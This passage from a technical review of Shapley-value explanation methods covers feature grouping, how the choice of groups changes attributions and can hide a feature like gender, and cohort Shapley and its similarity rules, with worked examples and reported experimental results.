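Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT with rectangular trees and other image explainers in seven experiments, which included image classification, object detection and finding defects in hazelnuts. Two of their four scores measure how the model's output changes as the highest-ranked pixels are added or removed. The other two measure how well those pixels overlap with the outline of the object. ShapBPT's average across the experiments was better than the rectangular tree's on all four scores. However, with a standard classifier on 574 images, the rectangular tree did slightly better when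 pixels were added.

The overlap scores favour a method that follows object outlines, even if the classifier relies on the background. One experiment avoids this by using an artificial model whose output is the share of the object's pixels that are visible. The correct credits are then known, and ShapBPT beat the rectangular tree at every budget tested in the main comparison. Because this model is additive, every tree would give the same credits with an unlimited budget, so ShapBPT's advantage comes entirely from reaching the object's outline in fewer splits. This fits Rashid and colleagues' finding that the rectangular tree needed a much larger budget to match ShapBPT's scores.

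Colour contributed most to the merging rule. In a test on 100 images, removing it reduced the best overlap score by 24%, compared with 4% for removing the perimeter.

Rashid and colleagues also asked 20 graduate students to rank four explanations for each of four images:

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM, which uses the network's gradients | 33% | 2.41 |
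| LIME, which fits a simple model to altered images | 10% | 2.56 |
| Rectangular tree | 6% | 3.24 |

ShapBPT's difference from the rectangular tree was highly significant, but its differences from the other two methods were not significant at the 5% level. The students said they liked the crisp, clean shapes, which are useful in an explanation but don't show that the credits are more accurate.

In the main classification experiment, Rashid and colleagues replaced absent pixels with uniform grey rather than sampling them from the data or estimating what the hidden part probably looked like. ShapBPT hides regions that are more natural than the rectangular tree's, but the classifier still receives a partly grey picture.

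## How the groups are chosen and how far the choice changes the result

There are five ways to partition three features. In the three-feature example, where the model is $x_2x_3$, $x_1$ is a copy of $x_2$ and there are 6 units of credit to divide, they give these joint group values:

| Partition | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| $\{x_1\},\{x_2\},\{x_3\}$ | 0, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 4 |
| $\{x_1,x_2\},\{x_3\}$ | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
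| $\{x_1,x_3\},\{x_2\}$ | 3, 3 | 6, 0 |
| $\{x_1\},\{x_2,x_3\}$ | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| $\{x_1,x_2,x_3\}$ | 6 | 6 |

The partition in the third row separates the twins, as the tree $((1,3),2)$ did. The value of its first group is

$$\phi_{\{1,3\}}=\tfrac12[v(13)-v(\emptyset)]+\tfrac12[v(123)-v(2)],$$

which is $\tfrac12(0)+\tfrac12(6)=3$ under the interventional rule and $\tfrac12(6)+\tfrac12(6)=6$ under the conditional one. Under the conditional rule, $x_1$ reveals $x_2$, so the group can produce the whole prediction without $x_2$ and leaves it no credit. The two rules now differ by 3 units for each group. Without any grouping, the largest difference was 2 units, so a bad grouping can be worse than none.

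The groups in the fourth row are dependent, so the conditional and interventional values agree there only by coincidence. If $x_3$ had a mean of 1 instead of 0, the conditional values would be 1 and 5, while the interventional ones would still be 0 and 6.

In the last row, the rules agree trivially because there is only one group, and the single number doesn't separate the features' contributions. Merging independent groups preserves the guaranteed agreement between the two rules but gives the user fewer numbers. The most informative partition with that guarantee is the finest one whose groups are independent, here $\{x_1,x_2\},\{x_3\}$. In real data, every feature may depend a little on the others, and then only the single group carries the guarantee. The analyst has to decide how much dependence between groups to tolerate.

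Ten features can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways and 20 features in about 52 trillion, so analysts cannot compare every grouping and need a rule for choosing one.

### Grouping by meaning

Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features either by type or by dependence, and say there is no gold standard. For a model of house prices, their groups by type include the house itself, luxury amenities, location and surroundings. Such groups are easy to name, but they can still depend on each other. In the car insurance example, income is in the personal information group and the car's value is in the car information group, although richer people tend to own more expensive cars.

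In *Why Groups Matter*, Chen, Chen and Ye offer a more specific rule. Features belong together if someone could reasonably have recorded the same facts in another form. A lender can count payments that are 30–59, 60–89 and at least 90 days late, or it can record running totals of the same payments. An analyst predicting bankruptcy can use a company's retained earnings or divide them by its assets. In one of their examples, the model is

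$$f=\sigma(-10+3x_1+4x_2+5x_3),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the features are assets, retained earnings and sales. With all three at 5 and absent values set to zero, assets and earnings have a summed value of 0.66. If the model takes the ratio of earnings to assets instead and makes the same predictions, their summed value is 0.50. The joint value is about 0.50 in both versions.

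Another reason to group features is that they have a known order of seriousness. When a late payment stays unpaid, it moves to the count of longer delays, and the attribution to late payments should not fall as a result. The summed value can fall, however. In the model $\sigma(-10+5x_1+10x_2-10x_3)$, let $x_1$ count shorter delays and $x_2$ longer ones. An applicant with three of each and $x_3=2$ has a summed value of 1.25 for late payments. If all six delays are long, the summed value falls to 1.00, while the joint value is about 1.00 in both cases.

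Chen, Chen and Ye found the same problem with a model trained on a public credit data set. They changed a payment in one applicant's record from 30–59 days late to 60–89 days late. The summed credit for late payments fell with Shapley values and with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes between a baseline and the target case, but not with Owen values.

This is a good argument for treating the three counts as one player, but it applies only where people know of equivalent records or an order of seriousness. It does not help decide whether to group income with home value. It also does not make the two value functions agree, because features that describe different subjects can still be dependent.

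### Grouping by dependence in the data

Correlation is the simplest measure of dependence, but it detects only straight-line relationships. If $x$ is symmetric around zero, $x$ and $x^2$ have a correlation of zero even though $x$ determines $x^2$.

Miroshnikov and colleagues therefore use the maximal information coefficient, which they take from earlier work by Reshef and colleagues. Imagine a scatter plot of two features with a grid drawn over it. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing a point's column reduces the uncertainty about its row. The coefficient is the highest value over all grids $G$ of

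$$\frac{I\bigl((X,Y)|_G\bigr)}{\log\|G\|},$$

where $\|G\|$ is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1 and penalizes complicated grids. The score is 0 only if the features are independent. Replacing income with its logarithm does not change it, because the logarithm preserves the order of the values.

To turn these scores into groups, Miroshnikov and colleagues define the distance between two features as 1 minus their score. Each feature starts as its own group, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members. This builds a tree, which the analyst cuts at a chosen height to get the groups.

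The test used seven simulated features. The first four were a variable $x_0$ and noisy versions of $x_0^2$, $\sin x_0$ and $x_0/2$. The fifth was independent of the rest, and the last two were the coordinates of a noisy circle. With a cut-off of 0.7, the information coefficient recovered the three independent groups. Correlation with the same cut-off joined only $x_0$ and $x_0/2$ and left the other five features ungrouped.

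Real data rarely have such an obvious place to cut. In the credit card client data, raising the cut-off only from 0.46 to 0.49 reduced the number of groups from 15 to 12. At 0.49, the six bill amounts formed one group, but the six monthly repayment records formed three pairs. Someone grouping by meaning would probably have put all six repayment records together.

With average linkage, two groups can have a large average distance even if one feature in the first closely tracks one in the second. Single linkage uses the smallest distance, which guarantees that features in different groups are farther apart than the cut-off. But it can chain many features into one large group through a series of close neighbours.

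Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, use a different measure, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For each feature $d$, they build a matrix $K_d$ that records how similar every pair of observations is on that feature. The score for two features is

$$\text{HSIC}(d,d')=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\text{tr}(HK_dHK_{d'}),$$

where $n$ is the number of observations, $H$ is a matrix that subtracts averages, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The score is high if observations that are similar on one feature also tend to be similar on the other. Like the information coefficient, it detects curved relationships.

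Instead of setting a cut-off, Kim and Park treat the features as a network whose links are weighted by the HSIC scores. They then compute the eigenvalues of the normalized graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes the network. If the network consisted of $K$ separate clusters, exactly $K$ eigenvalues would be zero. In real data, they use the largest gap between successive eigenvalues to set the number of groups, and then cluster the features.

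The resulting groups can still be strongly dependent. One of Kim and Park's data sets contains electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity through 12 leads. Lead III equals lead II minus lead I, so any two of these leads determine the third, but the method put them in three separate groups. In data on the S&P 500, the method grouped the day's opening, lowest and closing prices but left the highest price on its own. The interventional rule would still create impossible inputs, such as a day whose highest price is below its lowest.

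Dependence between features can also change over time. Kim and Park simulated this and compared fixed groups with groups recomputed for each period. Recomputing improved the overlap with the true pattern by 2.5%, well within the variation between runs, and took about 1.7 times as long.

### Grouping by how the model combines features

Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, group features that interact. Let $v$ measure the change from the average prediction, so that $v(\emptyset)=0$. Two sets of features $A$ and $B$ interact if

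$$v(A\cup B)-v(B)\neq v(A),$$

meaning that what $A$ adds depends on whether $B$ is known. Groups that do not interact need no averaging over orders of arrival, because each group always adds the same amount. The credit of a group $A$ is simply $v(A)$, which equals its joint group value.

The algorithm searches for these groups as follows:

1. Put the first feature in $A$ and all the others in $B$.
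2. Test whether $A$ and $B$ interact by more than a threshold $\varepsilon$, using a case drawn at random from the data.
3. If they do, split $B$ in half and test each half, continuing until single features remain. Add those that interact with $A$ to $A$.
4. Repeat with the enlarged $A$ until nothing more joins it. Then start a new group with the next remaining feature.

The cost is proportional to $n\log n$ for $n$ features, far less than for exact Shapley values.

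The interventional version groups features that the model combines. In the three-feature example, it puts $x_2$ and $x_3$ together because the model multiplies them, and leaves $x_1$ alone. The pair gets a credit of 6 and $x_1$ gets 0. Every rule based on dependence would instead pair $x_1$ with $x_2$ because they vary together, which gives each group 3. Choosing a grouping rule therefore brings back the original question of whether an explanation should follow the data or the model.

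Shapley Sets can also use the conditional value function, which detects both kinds of link. By Sivill and Flach's definition, $x_3$ then interacts with each of the twins, so all three features should form one group. But the result of their algorithm depends on the order in which the features are listed:

- If $x_1$ comes first, $v(123)-v(23)=0=v(1)$. The algorithm leaves $x_1$ alone and then joins $x_2$ and $x_3$.
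- If $x_2$ comes first, $v(123)-v(13)=0=v(2)$. The algorithm leaves $x_2$ alone and then joins $x_1$ and $x_3$.
- If $x_3$ comes first, it interacts with both twins, and all three features form one group.

The algorithm tests the first twin against a set that already contains the other twin, so the first twin adds nothing and the test misses its interaction with $x_3$. As a result, the conditional credit for $x_2$ alone can be zero in one listing, while in another $x_2$ belongs to a group with 6 units.

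Sivill and Flach report that the conditional groups varied a lot with the threshold $\varepsilon$, and that it is hard to know how much correlation to allow. They also acknowledge that the features of a model such as $x_1x_2x_3$ all end up in one group. Flexible models often have many small interactions, so the threshold may largely determine how many groups the user sees.

In tests with seven independent features, Shapley Sets recovered the groups in three known functions without error. Ordinary Shapley values had average errors between 0.34 and 1.14, but the test counted the whole group's value as the right answer for each member, so a method that divides the group's credit could not score well.

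In a more informative experiment, Sivill and Flach trained a model on five features, two of them dependent, then retrained it after adding a copy of one of those two. The average error of conditional Shapley values rose from 0.073 to 0.150, while that of conditional Shapley Sets rose only from 0.071 to 0.074. Here the copy joined the group instead of taking credit from other features.

### Experiments that compare groupings

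Kim and Park compared HSIC groups with groups based on correlation, random groups and no grouping. Their models process several measurements over time, so each player in their game is a group of measurements during one period. They removed the parts of the input with the highest credit first and measured how much the model's errors grew. A larger increase suggests that the explanation found inputs that mattered to the model. The table sets the score without grouping to 1 for each data set:

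| Grouping | Human activity | Power equipment | Electrocardiograms | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC | 1.57 | 1.28 | 1.16 | 1.44 |
| Correlation | 1.32 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Random groups did worse than no groups on all four data sets. Kim and Park used as many random groups as HSIC groups, so the advantage of the HSIC groups does not come merely from having fewer players. This is good evidence that the choice of groups matters. The experiments on credit card data lacked such a comparison.

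Kim and Park's result is weaker evidence that HSIC groups give the most accurate credits. When several features carry the same information, removing one does little harm because the model can use the others. Dependence-based groups tend to remove such features together, which increases the errors and therefore the score. Kim and Park also replaced absent values with averages when computing and testing the credits. Their results do not show whether the interventional and conditional credits of these groups agree.

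*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) proposes a consistency condition for nested image regions. If the model assigns a region to a category, it must assign every larger region in the tree that contains it to the same category. For example, if the model classifies a dog's face as a dog, it should also classify the face and its surrounding region together as a dog. Rectangular regions can fail this condition because they may add background clutter that changes the prediction.

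O-Shap first divides the image along its edges. It then runs the model on each region with the rest of the image masked, and merges neighbouring regions that receive similar scores. Zhou and colleagues offer a proof that the resulting tree satisfies their condition, but the proof assumes that a merged region's score is the average of its parts' scores, which need not be true for a neural network. The proof also requires the merged regions to have nearly equal scores, while the algorithm keeps merging until the whole image is one region.

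Having similar scores is also different from being dependent or interacting. In the three-feature example, each feature alone leaves the prediction at 0, so this rule would give no basis for choosing one pair over another.

On images from 50 categories, O-Shap's explanations overlapped with the objects better than those of ordinary SHAP (0.338 against 0.278), but SHAP did better on a measure based on rectangles drawn around the objects (0.615 against 0.471). Like the overlap scores in the tests of ShapBPT, both measures assume that the classifier relies on the object and not the background. Zhou and colleagues also compared their regions with rectangles and with superpixels (small patches of similar colour), but they show only example pictures for this comparison. The regions also depended on the edge detector's settings, and lowering one threshold from the 75th to the 50th percentile made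 the boundaries less precise.

### Choosing groups to hide a feature

A developer who is free to choose the groups can hide the contribution of an unwelcome feature. Suppose a lender's model adds three independent contributions to an applicant's predicted risk: 3 units for gender, −3 for income and 2 for late payments. If gender and income form one group called "personal information", the group's credit is 0 and late payments appear to be the only reason for the higher risk. The interventional and conditional values agree here, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. Looking at many applicants would help a little, because the contributions of gender and income would not cancel for all of them, but it would not show which of the two features was responsible.

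Grouping the other features can also change the credit of a feature left ungrouped. For example, a model multiplies ten independent features with mean zero, one of which is gender, and predicts 10. With the same value function, gender gets 5 units of credit if the other nine features form one group, but only 1 if each feature is its own group.

The choice of groups can also leave a declined loan applicant unsure what to change, even if the lender is honest. US lenders must give such an applicant an explanation, and a group can serve as one if the same remedy applies to all its features. An applicant given "late payments" as the reason knows what to avoid, however long each delay was. Chen, Chen and Ye's income group is less helpful because it combines monthly income with the share of income that goes to debts and living costs, so the applicant cannot tell whether earning more or paying off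 debt would help.

Groups based on dependence can be even harder to describe. In the S&P 500 data, Kim and Park's method grouped trading volume with the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility. A lender could use Owen values to identify the most important member of such a group, but for dependent members the answer may change with the value function.

One safeguard is to publish the groups and vary them. Jullum and colleagues suggest that explaining the same prediction with several groupings may be informative. This takes little computation when there are few groups. An auditor who suspects that a model uses gender can put gender in its own group and the remaining features in five others, which requires evaluating at most 64 sets of groups. If a lender also has to fix its main grouping before it sees the attributions, it is less able to choose a convenient one.

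However, putting gender in a different group from features that depend on it, such as occupation, can again cause the value functions to give different attributions to features the model doesn't use. An auditor therefore has to publish the value function along with the groups.

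## How cohort Shapley computes credit from observed cases

Grouping changes which sets of features enter the Shapley formula, but it does not specify how to fill in the absent features. Cohort Shapley, which Mase and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps each feature as a separate player and uses only the predictions for real cases, so it does not need to fill in any features.

### The algorithm

The calculation starts from a table of cases, with the features of each case and the model's prediction for it. The target case must be one of them. The user also needs a similarity rule for each feature. For a feature with few possible values, such as sex, "similar" can mean equal. For a continuous one, such as income, exact matches are rare, so it can mean within a chosen distance. There are four steps:

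1. Mark every case as similar or not similar to the target case on each feature separately.
2. For each set of features $S$, form the cohort $C(S)$ of all cases that are similar on every feature in $S$. They may or may not be similar on the other features. The cohort for the empty set is the whole data set.
3. Take the average prediction in each cohort:
$$v(S)=\frac{1}{|C(S)|}\sum_{i\in C(S)}f(x_i).$$
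4. Put these averages into the Shapley formula.

No cohort is empty, because the target case is always similar to itself. Suppose the average predicted risk is 10% among all loan applicants, 14% among those similar to the target applicant in age, and 9% among those similar in both age and income. If age comes first and income second, age adds 4 percentage points and income subtracts 5. Each feature's credit is the average of its changes over all orders.

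The credits add up to the average prediction in the smallest cohort, whose members are similar to the target case on every feature, minus the average prediction for the whole data set. If the target case is alone in that cohort, the total is its own prediction minus the data set average, as is usual for Shapley values.

Cohort Shapley never changes a feature's value or runs the model, so it works when the model is secret and only its predictions are available, as in Mase and colleagues' 2023 study of criminal risk scores. It also works with actual outcomes or the model's errors in place of the predictions. By linearity, a feature's credit for the errors is its credit for the outcomes minus its credit for the predictions.

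### Three binary features

Mase and colleagues illustrate the method with the model $f=x_1-2x_2$, which does not use the third feature, $x_3$. All three features are 0 or 1, and two values count as similar only if they are equal. The target case is $(0,0,0)$, for which the model predicts 0. The model predicts −2 when $(x_1,x_2)$ is $(0,1)$, 1 when it is $(1,0)$, and −1 when it is $(1,1)$.

The table compares two data sets. In the first, each of the eight combinations occurs once; in the second, $(1,1,0)$ is impossible. Each case appears as three digits, and brackets mark the case missing from the second data set.

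| Known features | Cohort | Mean, all eight cases | Mean without 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, (110), 111 | −1/2 | −3/7 |
| $x_1$ | 000, 001, 010, 011 | −1 | −1 |
| $x_2$ | 000, 001, 100, 101 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_3$ | 000, 010, 100, (110) | −1/2 | −1/3 |
| $x_1,x_2$ | 000, 001 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1,x_3$ | 000, 010 | −1 | −1 |
| $x_2,x_3$ | 000, 100 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| all three | 000 | 0 | 0 |

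With all eight cases, the credits are $(-\tfrac12,1,0)$. Whatever else is known, learning that $x_1=0$ lowers the mean by 1/2, learning that $x_2=0$ raises it by 1, and learning $x_3$ doesn't change it.

Without $(1,1,0)$, the formula gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac13\left(-\tfrac47\right)+\tfrac16\left(-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac16\left(-\tfrac23\right)+\tfrac13\left(-\tfrac12\right)=-\tfrac{139}{252},$$
$$\phi_2=\tfrac13\left(\tfrac{13}{14}\right)+\tfrac16(1)+\tfrac16\left(\tfrac56\right)+\tfrac13(1)=\tfrac{239}{252},$$
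$$\phi_3=\tfrac13\left(\tfrac{2}{21}\right)+\tfrac16(0)+\tfrac16(0)+\tfrac13(0)=\tfrac{8}{252},$$

or about −0.55, 0.95 and 0.03. The unused $x_3$ now gets a little credit because it carries information about the other two features. Among the seven cases, 3/7 have $x_2=1$, but among the three with $x_3=0$ only 1/3 do, and the same is true of $x_1$. Learning that $x_3=0$ makes it likelier that both of the others are 0 as well. Since $x_2$ has twice the weight of $x_1$ in the model, the mean rises by 2/21. This happens only when $x_3$ comes first.

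The interventional value function gives $(-\tfrac37,\tfrac67,0)$ for the same seven cases. The two rules differ more sharply for another model in the paper, $f=x_1x_2(1-x_3)$, which is 1 at $(1,1,0)$ and 0 elsewhere. If $(1,1,0)$ never occurs, every prediction in the data is 0, so cohort Shapley gives every feature a credit of 0. The interventional credits are $(-\tfrac1{42},-\tfrac1{42},\tfrac1{21})$. They come entirely from a hybrid input that combines the target's $x_3=0$ with the first two values of the case $(1,1,1)$.

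### Why this is a conditional method

With exact matching, the cohort for $S$ consists of the cases that share the target's values on $S$. The cohort's mean is therefore the conditional value function for the distribution of the observed data. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the same calculation as an algorithm that goes through the features in every possible order and deletes the cases that disagree with the target.

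In the three-feature example from the first section, cohort Shapley gives the same credits as the conditional rule. Suppose the data consist of $(2,2,3)$, $(2,2,-3)$, $(-2,-2,3)$ and $(-2,-2,-3)$, and the model is $x_2x_3$. Only the target, $(2,2,3)$, has both $x_1=2$ and $x_3=3$, so the mean prediction for that cohort is 6. The credits are $(1,1,4)$, not $(0,3,3)$.

If the similarity rule sorts a continuous feature into ranges, the method conditions on the range instead of the exact value.

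In the dispute over value functions, cohort Shapley therefore belongs with the methods that can credit features the model does not use. Critics object to such credit, but Mase and colleagues want it for detecting discrimination through proxies. They acknowledge that the method is still subject to the catch-22 that Kumar and colleagues described, because it depends on a distribution for the features, namely the observed data made coarser by the similarity rule.

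Other conditional methods rely on a second model. For example, *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) covers methods that train a separate regression for each set of features. Mase and colleagues argue that a similarity rule is easier to inspect, since anyone can list the people a defendant was compared with. They make a related objection to the original TreeSHAP, which also averages over observed cases but groups them using the model's own trees.

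However, a regression can use information from cases outside the cohort, while a cohort mean may rest on two or three predictions. Mase and colleagues measure the resulting uncertainty with the Bayesian bootstrap, which repeats the calculation many times with random weights on the cases. In 2026, Gnasso found that work on conditional Shapley values still dealt almost entirely with point estimates. He supplied large-sample confidence intervals, but for a feature's importance over a whole population, not for a single case.

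### House prices and Titanic passengers

Mase and colleagues compared cohort Shapley with baseline Shapley, an interventional method that takes the values of all absent features from one baseline point. They used each feature's average as the baseline.

Their first data set describes 506 areas around Boston with 13 features, which an XGBoost model uses to predict house prices. They explained the prediction for one area, chosen because some of its hybrids lie far from any real data, though they say many other areas have the same problem. Baseline Shapley gave the most credit to the crime rate, followed by the number of rooms and the share of "lower status" residents. Cohort Shapley gave the most to the number of rooms, the share of land zoned for large lots and the share of lower-status residents, and it ranked the crime rate among the least important features.

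Crime and zoning are strongly dependent. Either can be high, but no area in the data has high values of both. One hybrid combined crime and zoning values in a way that was far from any real area, and the model predicted a price of 14.17 for it, about half the 28.38 it predicted for the target. Mase and colleagues believe that this extrapolation produced the large credit for crime. That is plausible, but they did not test it. They could have, for instance, trained a second model and checked whether the credit changed.

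Cohort Shapley gives crime little credit partly because matching on the crime rate removes fewer areas than matching on the number of rooms, so it changes the mean less. The number of areas removed depends on the similarity threshold.

Cohort Shapley gives zoning credit although the model hardly uses it, if at all, while baseline Shapley gives it zero. Areas with more land zoned for large lots have fewer lower-status residents, so matching on zoning also selects for the share of lower-status residents, which the model does use.

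The second data set covers 1,045 Titanic passengers. A logistic regression predicts survival from six features: class, sex, age, fare and two counts of relatives aboard. For passengers with very high or very low predictions, cohort Shapley gave substantial credit to fare and less to sex, while baseline Shapley gave fare little. Part of the baseline credit came from unrealistic inputs, because the baseline was an average passenger whose sex was between male and female. When Mase and colleagues used each real passenger in turn as the baseline, unrealistic inputs contributed much less.

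They also counted how often mixing features produces unrealistic cases. They drew each feature independently from its own observed values and called the result realistic if at least one real case was similar to it on every feature. As a benchmark, they applied the same test to real cases that they had held out. With a distance threshold of 0.2, the results were:

| Data | Realistic among synthetic cases | Realistic among held-out real cases |
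|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 86% | 90–96% |
| Boston housing | about 13% | over 90% |

The gap is wide for the housing data, which has more features and stronger dependence between them. But the problem is smaller than the test suggests for the usual interventional estimate, because the test draws every feature separately and so breaks all the dependence in the data, whereas a typical hybrid mixes only two real cases.

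These comparisons show why the two methods disagree, but they cannot show which credits are right. Mase and colleagues say that the methods address different problems, and that testing which one better recovers "true" credits cannot settle which definition to use.

### The squared version

With exact matching, a feature's credits always average to zero over all cases, so this average can't show which features matter across a whole data set. For any set $S$ of features, averaging the cohort means over all target cases counts each mean once for every member of its cohort, which gives the overall mean. Every set of features therefore has the same average value, leaving nothing to divide among them. In the example with eight cases, $x_2$ gets a credit of 1 in the four cases where $x_2 = 0$ and −1 in the four where $x_2 = 1$.

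Mase and colleagues therefore define a second value function, the squared distance between the cohort mean and the overall mean:

$$v_{\text{sq}}(S)=\bigl(v(S)-v(\emptyset)\bigr)^2.$$

Averaged over all target cases, this is the variance of $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S]$, the part of the variation in predictions that the features in $S$ account for. Because Shapley values are linear, a feature's average credit in the squared version is its Shapley value in a game that divides the variance. Statisticians already used that value, called the Shapley effect, to measure a feature's importance over a whole data set, and the squared version splits it among individual cases.

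With all eight cases, the squared credits are $(-\tfrac14,\tfrac12,0)$ for the target $(0,0,0)$ and $(\tfrac34,\tfrac32,0)$ for $(0,1,0)$. They average $(\tfrac14,1,0)$ over all eight cases, so $x_2$ accounts for four-fifths of the variance. The credit for $x_1$ is negative at $(0,0,0)$ because $x_1$ moves the prediction back towards the average, while $x_2$ moves it away. The sign of a squared credit no longer shows whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, so the squared version is better for ranking features overall than for explaining a single decision.

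In the Titanic data, sex accounted for the most variance, followed by class and fare. A squared interventional version that used every passenger as a baseline gave totals nearly twice as large, as expected, because the average squared difference between two randomly drawn cases is twice the variance.

Dividing variance with the Shapley formula also gives credit to proxies, features that matter only through their correlation with others. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) compares the formula with another rule for dividing credit, PME. In a simulation with five proxies, the Shapley formula gave them a combined credit of 0.107, while PME gave them 0.00014 from the same estimated values for every set of features. The exact population values are 0.097 and 0. So the conditional approach gives proxies credit when combined with the Shapley formula,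 but not on its own.

### Computing cost and a version for many features

An exact calculation needs $2^d$ cohorts for $d$ features. This is manageable with 13 features and can be quicker than running the model on hybrids. Explaining all 506 Boston areas on a desktop computer took Mase and colleagues 24 minutes with cohort Shapley, 2.6 hours with baseline Shapley, and 5.8 hours with every area as a baseline. With hundreds of features, one has to sample the orders or approximate.

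Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, replace the strict cohorts with gradual ones. Each feature $j$ has a number $z_j$ between 0 and 1 that sets how strictly to require similarity on it. If $J_i$ is the set of features on which case $i$ is not similar to the target, the case has the weight

$$s_i(z)=\prod_{j\in J_i}(1-z_j),$$

and the weighted mean of the predictions is

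$$\nu(z)=\frac{\sum_i s_i(z)\,f(x_i)}{\sum_i s_i(z)}.$$

When every $z_j$ is 0, all cases count equally. When every $z_j$ is 1, only cases that match on every feature remain. The method raises all the $z_j$ together from 0 to 1 and credits each feature with its part of the change in the mean:

$$\psi_j=\int_0^1\frac{\partial\nu}{\partial z_j}(\alpha,\dots,\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

The method that Hama and colleagues call IGCS applies Integrated Gradients to the weighted mean instead of the model, so the model need not have gradients and the features can be binary. The computation at each step of the integral grows only in proportion to the number of cases times the number of features.

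In the example with eight cases, IGCS gives exactly the cohort Shapley credits. Without $(1,1,0)$, it gives about $(-0.59,0.99,0.03)$ instead of $(-0.55,0.95,0.03)$.

Hama and colleagues argue that the two methods should agree closely when there are many features. Integrated Gradients matches the Shapley value exactly for sums of products of the $z_j$. The numerator and denominator of $\nu(z)$ both have this form, but their ratio does not. But if every other case differs from the target on many features, the weights of those other cases are close to zero for most choices of $z$. The denominator is then almost exactly 1, the weight of the target itself, so the ratio has nearly the right form. Hama and colleagues prove that this holds over almost the whole range of $z$ when the number of features is much larger than the logarithm of the number of cases.

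The theorem gives little assurance that IGCS is accurate, because hardly any credit arises in the region it covers. In that region the other cases have almost no weight, so the mean is already close to the target's own prediction. For example, if each of 2,000 other cases differs from the target on 100 features, their combined weight falls below 1% of the target's by $\alpha=0.12$. Nearly all of the change in the mean therefore occurs before that point, where the approximation is poor. Experiments are needed to establish whether IGCS is accurate.

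The first experiment used 2,000 particle collisions recorded at CERN, with 16 features, few enough to compute cohort Shapley exactly. A neural network predicted the mass of a pair of electrons. Hama and colleagues scored each method by how well it ranked the features. They revealed the target's features from the highest credit to the lowest and tracked the cohort mean. The score is the area between the resulting curve and a straight line, so a ranking does well if its first few features move the mean a lot. They then repeated the test with hybrids, switching features one by one from a baseline case's values to the target's:

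| Method | Score with cohort means | Score with hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort Shapley | 10.2 | 5.8 |
| IGCS | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Weighting cases by distance | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| Integrated Gradients on the model | 2.3 | 18.3 |
| KernelSHAP | not run | 18.5 |
| Random order | −0.5 | not reported |

IGCS comes close to exact cohort Shapley on both scores, which is good evidence that it ranks features in nearly the same way. The scores do not help in choosing between cohort and interventional methods, because each kind does best on the test that uses its own value function. (The columns also have different scales, since the hybrid test used pairs of cases with very different predictions.)

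In the second experiment, a model used 1,024 binary features of a molecule's structure to predict how readily the molecule dissolves in fat rather than water. Exact cohort Shapley was impossible to compute, so Hama and colleagues compared IGCS with random sampling of orders. IGCS scored 0.32 in about half a second per molecule. Sampling scored 0.05 in the same time, and 0.15 with half a million samples, which took 75 seconds. The comparison shows that sampling was too noisy to rank the features well, but it doesn't show how close IGCS came to the exact credits.

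Hama and colleagues also used this data set to look for the causes of a model's mistakes. For the molecule with the largest error, they computed credits for both the true value and the prediction. The prediction's credit fell furthest below the true value's for a fragment that only 26 of the 2,000 molecules contain. The fragment's credit was 0.032 for the true value but 0.009 for the prediction, which suggests that the model had not learned its effect.

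*ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a neural network that estimates credits from only a table of features and predictions. Cohort Shapley already worked from the same information in 2019, although the paper calls its own method the first for settings without access to the model. The paper is right that without the model, we cannot find out how its prediction would respond to a change in one feature, so only explanations that are "true to the data" are possible. This limit also applies to cohort Shapley.

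## How the similarity rule changes cohort Shapley values

Cohort Shapley can give quite different credits for the same predictions, depending on which cases the user counts as similar to the target case.

### Four rules

Write $x_{tj}$ for the target case's value on feature $j$ and $x_{ij}$ for another case's value. Mase and colleagues give formulas for the first three of these rules in their 2020 paper, and the 2023 paper adds the fourth:

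- Exact match: $x_{ij}=x_{tj}$.
- Fixed distance: $|x_{ij}-x_{tj}|\le\delta_j$, where someone who knows the subject chooses $\delta_j$.
- Relative distance: $|x_{ij}-x_{tj}|\le\delta_j|x_{tj}|$.
- Bins: both values fall in the same range.

Titanic passengers counted as similar on class, sex and each of the two counts of relatives if their values matched exactly, and on age and fare if their values differed by less than a tenth of the full range. For the Boston areas, the threshold was a tenth of the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, so a few extreme values could not widen it.

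Each rule can give odd results. With a relative distance of 10%, an income of 90 is similar to a target income of 100, but an income of 100 is not similar to a target income of 90. If the target value is zero, only other zeros match. Bins can separate close values and group distant ones. Mase and colleagues used the age groups under 25, 25–45 and over 45, taken from earlier work on criminal risk scores, so a 25-year-old is similar to a 44-year-old but not to a 24-year-old.

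A fixed distance has no such edges, but its cohorts overlap, so a feature's credits need not average to zero over all cases as they do with exact matches or bins. For example, if three cases have values 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature and predictions 0, 0 and 3, a distance threshold of 1 gives cohort means of 0, 1 and 1.5. These average 5/6, while the overall mean is 1, so the credits average −1/6.

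### The two extremes

Suppose every feature is continuous, no two cases share a value, and only exact matches count. The first feature to arrive then removes every case except the target. Write $\bar f$ for the average prediction over the whole data set. The value function is $\bar f$ for the empty set and $f(x_t)$ for every other set, so only one term of the Shapley formula is not zero:

$$\phi_j=\frac1d\bigl[f(x_t)-\bar f\,\bigr].$$

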